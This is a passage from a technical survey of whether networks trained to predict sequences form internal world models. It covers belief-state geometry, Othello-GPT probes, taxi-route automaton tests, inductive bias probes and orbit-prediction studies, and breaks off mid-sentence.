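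The Random-Random-XOR process (RRXOR) separates the two explanations. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs about them, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs. These distances closely followed the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They matched the distances between next-token forecasts much less well (R² = 0.31), so the network keeps information that it does not need to predict the next token.

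The comparison somewhat favours the theory, because the researchers fitted the linear map to the beliefs before measuring distances. But a linear map cannot separate beliefs that the activations do not distinguish. The RRXOR geometry did not appear in linear form in any single layer, only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers into one list. They explain that a network can drop distinctions before its last layer if the next token does not depend on them, and the theory does not specify where in the network a belief should be.

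The theorem applies to recurrent networks, which have only their internal state to carry the past forward, so it does not settle whether transformers need these beliefs. A transformer can look back at all earlier tokens, and Shai and colleagues call the implication for such networks "much less obvious". The network with hand-chosen weights that predicts perfectly without the linear geometry was built for RRXOR. The experiments by Shai and colleagues therefore support a hypothesis about what training produces. They also involve no interventions, so they show that the beliefs can be decoded but not that the network uses them.

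### How attention approximates the update

Belief updating works through the tokens one after another. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between token positions, handles them in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the update would look like if each earlier token could only add its own separate correction. For Mess3, the approximate belief at position d is then

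π + Σₛ (1 − 3x)ᵈ⁻ˢ (bₛ − π)

Here π is equal belief in all states, bₛ is the belief based on token s alone, and x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. With x = 0.15, each step back multiplies a token's influence by 0.55.

In a transformer with one layer, the activations after attention form a fractal that matches this formula and differs visibly from the true belief geometry. The next block, which processes each position separately, then transforms this fractal into the true belief geometry. Piotrowski and colleagues do not fully describe how. They had observed the exponential decay of attention before they derived the formula, so the formula explained the decay after the fact.

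The formula can be tested more strictly when x is above ⅓. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so the corrections must alternate in sign. The weights of an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce this pattern. In these cases, transformers with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, and adding a second head produced the predicted pattern. The activations halfway through the network therefore have a precise structure that depends partly on how transformers are built, and someone who assumed that it mirrored the source of the data would misread it.

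### Beliefs without ordinary hidden states

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) studies two processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. The first, the Bloch Walk, can be generated by a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory. An observer can then represent everything relevant about the past as a point in a disc. The second, the Moon process, has no finite quantum generator either, but update matrices acting on three numbers can describe it.

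Networks were predicted to show the geometry of the smallest such description, whatever their architecture. After a linear fit, the angles between belief points in transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) matched the predicted ones with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. For ordinary approximations based on the last three tokens, the R² was 0.36 to 0.56 on these two processes. Randomly initialised networks fitted the geometry badly, so the match came from training.

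The networks ran on ordinary computers and were trained on ordinary sequences of symbols, so the result does not mean that anything quantum produced the data. It does weaken the idea that the geometry represents the machine behind the data. Many different machines can generate exactly the same sequences, and a network trained only on the sequences cannot determine which one did. The predictive vectors always determine a forecast of the whole future, but Riechers and colleagues point out that they need not be probabilities of hidden states.

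### Keeping separate things separate

The theory also predicts how compact an ideal predictor's beliefs can be. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five small processes running side by side, three of the Mess3 type and two Bloch Walks. Each of the 432 combinations of their outputs is a single token, so the five parts are not visible in the data. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Because the processes are independent, an observer can instead keep five separate two-dimensional beliefs, ten dimensions in total, without losing information.

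The paper predicted that transformers would use about ten dimensions, that the five beliefs would lie at right angles to one another, and that networks would use this arrangement even when they had room for the joint belief. In the trained networks, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. The five beliefs lay at approximately right angles. Networks with 480-dimensional residual streams also represented the beliefs separately, although they had room for the joint belief.

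The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because an observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, the beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps, and expanded later if the noise was strong enough. They trained without weight decay, the penalty that probably drives grokking in modular addition, so something else must cause this tendency toward a compact form. The experiment shows that the networks split their forecasts into parts, but it does not repeat the RRXOR test of whether they keep more information than the next forecast requires, because the forecast for each process's next output again determines the belief about that process.

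Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the idea to processes that influence each other, which they describe as agents that receive each other's outputs. They predicted that a transformer would hold a separate belief about each agent and that its forecasts would depend on these beliefs. To test whether the forecasts depend on the beliefs, they took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and inserted it into the activations. The edit closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the transformer's forecast and that of an ideal observer who held the altered belief, which is evidence that the network uses the belief. The same kind of edit did not work well on some other processes.

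A further experiment hid one agent's outputs from the transformer. The theory predicted a more complex representation despite the reduced data, because the observer now has to track how the agents' states depend on each other. The ideal belief grew from 8 to about 22 dimensions. In the trained networks, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variation rose from 16 to 27 on average. The same world can therefore require a more complex internal structure when the data omit part of it, as text always does.

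Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that *any* process with two streams of outputs can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. So finding two separate beliefs in a network does not show that two agents produced the data.

### A walker on a grid

In Mess3, the belief geometry looks nothing like the machine. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026) studied a case where the ideal predictor's state does look like a place. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps up, down, left or right. It must finish at a fixed point, and all routes that do so are equally likely. Predicting its future requires only its position (x, y) and the number of steps taken, t.

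If the walker must return to the start, its next move has a simple formula. Let u = x + y and v = x − y, let τ be the number of steps left, and let Δu and Δv be the changes that the move would cause, each either +1 or −1. The probability of the move is

¼ (1 − uΔu/τ) (1 − vΔv/τ)

For example, a walker who is two squares to the right of the start after six steps goes left with probability 0.33, right with 0.18, and up and down with 0.24 each.

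The researchers trained transformers on three versions of this walk: one that returns to the start, one with two possible endpoints, and one that returns to the start around obstacles. After the first attention block, the activations encode x/t, y/t and a measure of elapsed time. Attention computes x/t and y/t by taking a plain average of the moves. Each move contributes a vector in its direction, and opposite moves cancel, so the average is the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. The three quantities account for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations at that stage, and their layout is similar in all three versions. Later stages turn this representation into a forecast that suits the particular endpoints and obstacles.

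The researchers worked out the ideal predictions in advance and designed the obstacles as a test. With the obstacles in place, the walker can only move up or down from (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), with equal probability, but what happens later differs because only (0, 0) is the endpoint. The networks represented the three positions differently, much as the RRXOR network had represented beliefs with the same forecast differently. By contrast, the researchers chose the logarithm of t afterward, as the curve that best fitted the time component.

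The networks may not have needed to keep the positions apart. Averaging the moves to get the position takes almost no computation, so the extra detail may be a by-product of attention. A comparison with 60 recurrent networks supports this interpretation of the geometry. They reached the same loss, and linear probes could also recover the position from their activations, but the position was mixed with other information and did not form a separate stage. Although good prediction requires information about position, the map-like layout depends on the architecture.

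### From known processes to text

All these experiments use processes that the researchers wrote themselves, because the update rule needs the matrices, and nobody has such matrices for English. In principle, a hidden Markov model can represent any source of text if it is allowed infinitely many states, but then we can no longer tell from the theory what the states are. They could correspond to facts about the world, an author's intentions, habits of wording, or combinations that have no name.

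Scale is another obstacle. The 2024 experiments by Shai and colleagues involved three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. For a realistic board game or natural language, the full belief would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a real model would have to compress it. The theorem about ideal prediction does not specify what to discard. A model that falls slightly short of the ideal can merge pasts whose differences rarely matter, and networks trained on games sometimes merge positions that allow the same next moves.

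The theorem rules out merging pasts that have different futures, but it does not require a predictor to merge pasts that have the same future. A predictor that stored every token verbatim and computed each forecast from scratch would satisfy it. The need for good forecasts therefore cannot fully explain the tidy geometry in trained networks. Something else must contribute, such as the tendency to keep beliefs separate or the way attention takes averages.

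A perfect belief state describes what an observer can infer about the world, which may look quite different from the world itself. In Mess3, the world consists of three states and the moves between them, but the network contains a fractal that few people would trace back to such a machine. On the grid, the walker's moves reveal its position, so the belief matches the position and resembles a map. The representation looks most like the world when the data leave little doubt about the world's state. An ideal predictor reading a murder mystery would have to represent a suspicion that shifts with the clues, even though the culprit stays the same.

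### Regulators and agents

Two results about control seem to lead more directly from good performance to a model of the world. The older one comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator, in their sense, responds to a system to keep some outcome as steady as possible, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The outcome depends on both the system's state and the regulator's action, and a good regulator minimises the outcome's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

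Conant and Ashby conclude that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. If different actions in the same state led to different outcomes, settling on one action could make the outcome more predictable. If they led to the same outcome, varying the action would be needlessly complex. The regulator's action is therefore a function of the system's state, and this function is all that "model" means in the theorem. The function can assign the same action to many different states, and it describes only the regulator's behavior, not its internal parts.

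A text predictor in training does not regulate anything, because its forecasts do not change the text that follows. If the prediction loss is treated as the outcome to control, the theorem implies only that the forecast depends on the situation in a fixed way, which is also true of a lookup table.

The newer result has a stronger conclusion. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can observe the state of its environment and achieves many different goals, including ones that take many steps, nearly as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that anyone who watches its choices can estimate the environment's transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more competent and can handle longer goals.

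The proof uses pairs of competing goals. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent can aim either for the door to open at most k times in 100 pulls or for it to open more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, so the k at which its choice switches shows roughly how often the lever works. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that cannot see the full state.

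Richens and colleagues infer that a capable general agent must encode a world model in its activations, because those activations determine its choices. This guarantees that the information is there, but not that it forms a map, a ring or any other structure that a linear probe could find. The premises exclude a passive text predictor, which has no goals and takes no actions whose effects it must anticipate. A language model that reliably carried out many long tasks in some environment could meet the premises, but only for that environment.

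The corresponding result for a passive predictor is almost trivial, because its forecasts already amount to a complete model of the distribution of texts. To infer that it also models the things the texts describe, we need to know how closely the texts depend on those things.

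## Models of games and street maps, where the true state is known

A short program can compute the true state of a board game from any list of moves, whereas nobody can compute the true state behind a passage of English text. The program can also compute the legal next moves and how they would change if one piece were different. Researchers can therefore compare a network's activations with the correct answer for every input, and check whether editing those activations has the effect it should. The same is true of a street map, with intersections as states and turns as moves. Each list of moves leads to exactly one state, so an ideal observer has no uncertainty and the belief state is the true state.

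### A board that nobody supplied

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change squares far away, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with one token for each of the 60 squares a player can choose. The training data included neither the rules nor the layout of the board. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a network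 trained without any game that opens on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

The researchers then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the 27 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong on the trained network's best layer, but at least 25 per cent wrong on the untrained network.

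To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations, from a middle layer through to the last, until the probe reported a different disc there. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most likely moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per case to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can produce. No game in the training data ever reached such a board, so the second result is hard to explain if the network only learned which moves tend to follow which.

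The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. Both players follow the same rules, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) therefore labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from that player's point of view. A black disc that stays in place is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, so if the network records ownership, no fixed direction in its activations stands for "black". With the new labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent with the black and white labels.

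This also made editing much simpler. Adding a single vector at each layer to turn "yours" into "mine" left 0.10 errors per case, slightly fewer than the earlier method, and the same technique could erase a disc. Nanda and colleagues regard this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", because someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network did not represent the board accurately.

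*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe also recovers the board from an Othello model with a single layer, so a deep network is not required. The amount or type of training data seems to matter more than depth. When Li and colleagues trained the same eight-layer network on about 112,000 championship games, its top prediction was illegal in 5.17 per cent of cases, and even the more flexible probes misclassified at least 9.4 per cent of squares.

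### One calculation or many local rules

The board state can be decoded from Othello-GPT, and the network uses it, but the network does not necessarily compute it compactly. It could use one general procedure for flipping discs or a large collection of rules for particular squares.

Nanda and colleagues found an early sign that the network may not always derive its moves from its internal representation of the board. If it always did, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first, even when the researchers checked only the squares that make each legal move legal. But editing this representation late in the game changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The researchers suggest that the network has several mechanisms, including simpler ones that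 work when the board is nearly full and most empty squares are legal.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 interim report from a training programme run by Nanda, examined individual parts of the network. One rule it found is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule gives the wrong answer when the line contains no discs to trap, and later layers usually correct the mistake.

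The second half of the network contains many neurons that respond to specific patterns of discs. Othello has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, such as a line of the opponent's discs with the player's own disc at the far end. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns allowing the same move. Neurons in three layers covered 75.2 per cent of all patterns under a strict accuracy criterion. Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 per cent on average. This fits a system with many overlapping rules, but each neuron's effect is small.

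The report's "best guess" is that the network has learned only a bag of independent heuristics, though the report cannot rule out a single short algorithm alongside them. The network has room for a long list of rules. At the estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, its 25 million parameters could hold about 11 megabytes, while a program for Othello's rules needs a few kilobytes at most.

A reader's comment on the report suggests why a transformer may be unable to use the short algorithm. A person updates the board after each move, starting from the previous board. In a transformer, each layer can use only what earlier layers computed at previous moves. If the network finishes computing the board in layer 5, only later layers can use that result at the next move, which is too late to help compute the new board by layer 5. The network therefore has to work out the board from the whole list of moves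 each time, with only eight layers to do so. The many local rules may therefore reflect the limits of the architecture as much as a failure to compress.

### Routes through Manhattan

The editing experiments check only the next move, which is a weak test of whether a network represents the whole state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain the problem using deterministic finite automata, which have a finite set of states and a fixed table that gives the next state for every valid token. A model *recovers* the automaton if, after any valid sequence, it accepts exactly the continuations that the automaton allows. They prove that a model does this if and only if it is always right about which next tokens are valid, but a model that is almost always right can still be far from recovering the automaton.

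Their example is a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A predictor that always gives every column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board. But if each column has room for 1,000 discs, the predictor's next move is valid in over 99 per cent of states, because columns are rarely full. Two boards can also allow the same moves for the next two turns and differ only in which moves are possible much later.

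The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about automata, states that for any two different states of a minimal automaton, some continuation is valid from one and not the other. Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this:

- *Sequence compression*: two sequences that lead to the same state should have the same continuations. If the model accepts a continuation after one of them but not after the other, it has failed to recognise that the states are the same.
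- *Sequence distinction*: two sequences that lead to different states should have different continuations. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second, and let A₁ and A₂ be the continuations the model accepts after each sequence. The model's recall is |B ∩ (A₁ \ A₂)| / |B|, the share of true differences it reproduces. Its precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real.

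The uniform Connect-4 predictor has a recall of zero, because it accepts the same continuations everywhere.

For the main experiment, the researchers generated turn-by-turn directions between the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some transformers on shortest routes, some on slight variations of those routes and some on random walks. The transformers did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100 per cent of their predicted turns were valid, they usually found the shortest path between two intersections, and the current location appeared to be decodable from their activations.

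The new tests showed that the models were very far from recovering the street map. The maps that the researchers reconstructed from each model's behaviour bore little resemblance to Manhattan and included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers crossing other streets. Route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. This failure matters more than the strange maps, because a navigator with a correct map can plan a new route from any intersection. A reconstructed map may make a model look worse than it usually performs, because the map has to accommodate rare wrong turns as well as the many correct ones.

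A trained network gives every token some probability, so the tests also require researchers to set a threshold above which a continuation counts as accepted. Vafa and colleagues tried several thresholds. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) treats this dependence on a threshold as a weakness and proposes a test that avoids it by using adversarial sequences, which are inputs chosen to expose errors.

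### Which distinctions a model falls back on

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test what a trained network carries over to new tasks. Any learner that sees only a few examples has to fill in the rest, and its inductive bias determines how. If a network has learned that the world consists of certain states, it should fill the gaps by state. Their *inductive bias probe*, which they also apply to planetary orbits, works like this:

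1. Assign each state a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 sequences with the labels of their states. (Fine-tuning means training an existing network a little further on new data.)
3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all, and compare the predictions across the copies.

Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to and m(x) the label a fine-tuned copy predicts. The inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) and towards distinguishing state (D-IB) are

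R-IB = P[ m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − P[ m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

The researchers rescale R-IB and D-IB so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gives every sequence the same label scores 1 on R-IB but 0 on D-IB, so neither score means much alone.

The two test worlds are Othello and the lattice, a line of up to five positions. In the lattice, an agent starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead to position 2, so a network that has learned the positions should give both sequences the same label. The table compares networks first trained to predict the next token with networks that learned the small tasks from random initial weights. RNN stands for recurrent neural network, and Mamba is a newer design that also carries a state from token to token.

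| Network (untrained → trained) | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
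| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

On the five-position lattice, training raised R-IB for every network and D-IB for all but the transformer. On Othello, training lowered D-IB for all five networks. The transformer's R-IB did not change beyond the margin of error and its D-IB was clearly lower after training, although its top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. By these measures, learning to predict Othello moves did not make the transformer more likely to use the board as the basis for new tasks.

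The choice of test data may explain the untrained transformer's suspiciously good score. In ordinary games, sequences that lead to the same board are nearly always reorderings of the same moves, so a network could do well just by recognising reorderings. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same ten moves. But they also tested every shorter beginning of these openings, for 2,100 inputs in total. These beginnings don't all contain the same moves, and the set of moves played so far reveals much about the board. An untrained transformer may be able to detect that set without tracking any discs.

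Training also helped considerably on less artificial tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to say whether black or white had more discs, the transformer's accuracy was 95.6 per cent with previous training on Othello games and 75.4 per cent without. Across the networks, higher inductive bias scores went with better results on such tasks. The Othello training had evidently taught the transformer something about the board, even though the probe's main scores do not show it. (Another objection is that fine-tuning may damage the very structure it is meant to reveal.)

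The networks seem to rely on which moves are legal next. The trained transformer's D-IB is 0.458 when two different boards allow the same next moves and 0.625 when they allow different ones. The gap is statistically significant for all five networks. In another experiment, a Mamba model fine-tuned to output the whole board often got it wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

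An ideal predictor would keep such boards apart. The D-IB scores show that the network tends to merge them after a small amount of fine-tuning, but the differences may still be present in its activations. Nanda and colleagues could train their linear probe on up to 3.5 million games, and the probe only had to recover the board from 512 numbers. A network fine-tuned on just 100 labelled examples will tend to rely on the most prominent distinctions. A probe can therefore decode the board with high accuracy even if the network doesn't use the board by default when it learns something new.

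### Perfect fit without the rule

Two papers from September 2026 examine when a network trained on examples learns the rule behind them. For *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built worlds of 1,024 states in which actions move from one state to another. In one world, "left" leads from each state to a fixed, randomly chosen state, and "right" always undoes "left". A network that has learned this rule, and was trained on an example in which "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, can predict that "right" leads from 1 to 2. Detkov and Thomson left 5 per cent of the transitions out of training, all of which can be worked out from the rule and the other 95 per cent.

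They trained networks on the same paths in two ways. In next-state training, the input includes each intermediate state, as in "state 5, left, state 9, right", and the network predicts what follows. In compositional training, the input leaves those states out ("state 5, left, right"), so the network has to keep track of them itself. With next-state training, every type of network fitted the observed transitions but did no better than chance on the missing ones. Larger networks, larger worlds and longer training made no difference. With compositional training, accuracy averaged 96 per cent on this rule and two others. Neither method worked for a rule that repeating an action a few times leads back to the start.

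Limited storage can't explain the difference, because even the smallest network could hold the full table for two actions more than fifty times over. In next-state training, a stored table predicts every training example perfectly, so learning the rule would not lower the prediction loss. Compositional training can also succeed with a table, but the network must use the result of one action as the starting point for the next, and this somehow favours a representation in which "right" undoes "left". Othello transcripts and taxi routes also leave out the states, which may help to explain why networks trained on them represent positions at all.

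Even after compositional training, networks extend a rule only a short way beyond the transitions they observed. Detkov and Thomson define proof depth as the number of rounds of inference needed to derive a missing transition from the observed ones. In a world where the order of two actions doesn't matter, a network trained on two-action paths was right on 95 per cent of transitions at depth one, 49 per cent at depth two and 15 per cent at depth three. Training on four-action paths raised accuracy at depth two to 95 per cent.

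The other paper, *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026), uses cellular automata on an 8 × 8 grid instead of a single row. A table of 18 entries determines each cell's next state from its current state and the number of its neighbours that are on. There are 262,144 such tables, including the one for the Game of Life. A network receives eight frames produced by a table that was not used in training and has to predict the next eight. A conventional image network predicted 96.3 per cent of cells correctly, but it got all 512 cells in the eight frames right in only 18.9 per cent of cases. A network can therefore score high on single cells without having fully learned the rule.

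Larger models did not reliably perform better. Standard transformers with two, four, six and eight layers completed 25.8, 85.6, 37.3 and 52.7 per cent of the sequences. A specially designed network with only 2,600 parameters completed all of them. It stores each observed situation together with what happened to the cell one frame later, so it can look up the matching case. A compact solution therefore exists, but ordinary training often does not find it, even in networks with over two thousand times as many parameters.

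Guo and Liu also tested a diffusion model, which generates frames by gradually removing noise. When it produced all eight frames of the Game of Life together, it completed 42.2 per cent of the sequences correctly. When the same network, with unchanged parameters, finished each frame before starting the next, it completed 99.9 per cent correctly. A wrong output therefore does not prove that a network lacks the rule, because the generation method can keep the rule from taking effect. This applies to behavioural tests in general, including those on the taxi models.

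### From closed worlds to sentences

Othello-GPT shows that training a network only to predict sequences can produce a representation of what the sequences are about, but the taxi models show that even near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent map. Both results bear on language models, which are also trained to predict the next token. They also show that whether a network appears to have a world model depends on the test, since the same kind of network can pass when tested with a linear probe and fail when tested on longer continuations or new tasks.

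Experiments on games and street maps cannot show how often a language model has an internal structure that represents the state of the world. A large language model has far too little capacity to store its training data, which should increase the pressure to share one representation among many tasks, while Othello-GPT has far more capacity than its game requires. Text also describes the same situation in many ways and often states the facts outright, which a list of moves never does. But almost any sentence can follow another, so nobody can list the valid continuations of a text and use them to check whether two texts leave a model in the same state.

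Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a small part of language that has clear rules. Detkov and Thomson took 512 people and their relationships from Wikidata, a public database of facts, renamed the people, and fine-tuned language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on sentences about them. Some sentences named the person in between ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera"), while others left her out ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). They then tested the models on relationships that followed from these facts but had not appeared in that form in training. Accuracy averaged 1 per cent with the person in between named, but with her left out it was 73 per cent for grandparents and 45 per cent for predecessors and successors.

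The grandparent result is less impressive than it looks, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" already states who Dana's grandparent is. The model only has to treat "parent's parent" and "grandparent" as equivalent. In a corresponding artificial world, accuracy fell from 92 to 50 per cent when the researchers removed such shortcuts. Neither type of sentence taught the models to infer from "Dana's parent is Ines" that Dana is Ines's child. In an artificial family tree where everyone has exactly one child, models with compositional training made this inference with 99 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 63 per cent when there was a 10 per cent chance of a second child. Parents in the Wikidata sample have 2.5 children on average.

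## Whether a model that predicts orbits contains Newton's law

Unlike an Othello board, which has one correct description, a planet's path has two that give the same positions. Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of force that also covers falling bodies and tides. A network trained only on planetary positions could predict them using either description, so orbits can be used to test whether a network trained to predict data also learns the law behind it.

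Three studies reached different conclusions. In the paper that reported their Othello scores, Vafa and colleagues concluded that a very accurate orbit model did not apply Newton's law. In February 2026, one group replied that a transformer represents the force precisely if it sees only the most recent positions. Another replied that an ordinary transformer already represents the force and that the earlier test had damaged the representation.

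### Two recipes for the same path

Kepler's recipe is to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. The planet's distance r from the star is

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ)

where a is half the ellipse's longest diameter, e is its eccentricity (0 for a circle, close to 1 for a very elongated ellipse), and θ is the angle from the point of closest approach. A second formula, known as Kepler's equation, gives the planet's place on the ellipse at any time.

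Newton's recipe needs only the current position and velocity. The star accelerates the planet towards itself by GM/r², where M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the star, then for a short time step Δt

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − Δt² GM **r**(t)/r(t)³

The first two terms continue the latest movement in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the star. Repeating the step traces out the orbit.

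*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes the progression from Tycho Brahe's observations through Kepler to Newton as growing compression, because a few orbital elements can replace a thick book of coordinates. But for a single undisturbed planet, Newton's law gives no shorter a description than Kepler's laws. In a plane, Kepler's description takes five numbers: the ellipse's size, eccentricity and orientation, the planet's starting point, and the period. Newton's also takes five: two for position, two for velocity, and GM. Newton's law compresses more when it also covers other things, such as planets pulling one another off their ellipses. Training on undisturbed orbits alone therefore does little to make a network learn the law of force.

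### Fine-tuning an orbit model to predict forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had a star and up to ten planets, with positions recorded every week or every six months. The researchers divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), and gave each bin its own token. They ignored the pull between planets and computed the paths by solving Kepler's equation.

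On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. Going by the errors in the paper, repeating the last position would already give an R² of about 0.998. The transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's, and about 1,000 times smaller when it predicted 100 steps ahead.

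The researchers then applied their inductive bias probe, in which they fine-tune copies of a network on small datasets and examine how the copies generalise. The copies often produced similar outputs for orbits with very different positions, velocities and masses, and different outputs for orbits in which these were nearly the same. In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system, using the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

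To find out what law the predictions implied, they fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in 9,000 systems with one star and one planet. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star. On five samples of predictions, the search returned five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. For comparison, the researchers gave the true positions, velocities and masses to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar labelled cases. Symbolic regression recovered the correct law from its predictions all five times.

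Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. The five formulas show that no short formula fits this function well, but they are weak evidence of how many laws the network contains.

The comparison with the simple method is also uneven, because only the simple method was given the planet's mass. The force on a planet is proportional to this mass, which varied by a factor of 10,000 in the simulations. The transformer could not infer the mass from the orbit, since heavy and light planets follow practically the same path around a star. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data.

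Two other results suggest that the missing masses cannot explain the whole failure. In one variant, the two bodies had similar masses, so both moved noticeably and their motion contained information about both masses. Symbolic regression still gave a wrong law, with the force proportional to m₁/exp(r). In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the force vectors so that the largest on each orbit had length 1, which removes the effect of the masses. The transformer only had to produce vectors that point to the sun and shrink with distance, but it did not do so reliably.

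The researchers also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five orbits, the prompt included 450 positions and the strength of the force at ten of them, without identifying those ten values as forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor. Yet Newton's law must have appeared many times in the text these models learned from, and all of them can state it when asked. The test therefore measures whether a model applies a law without being told that it is relevant, which requires more than containing the law.

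### How coordinates and context change the representation

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in how the transformer receives positions. Each of the 7,000 tokens starts training with its own random list of numbers, so nothing in the network initially marks bin 3,500 as a neighbour of bin 3,501. The researchers fitted a linear probe to these lists in the trained transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, and it recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit with these coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds.

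In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

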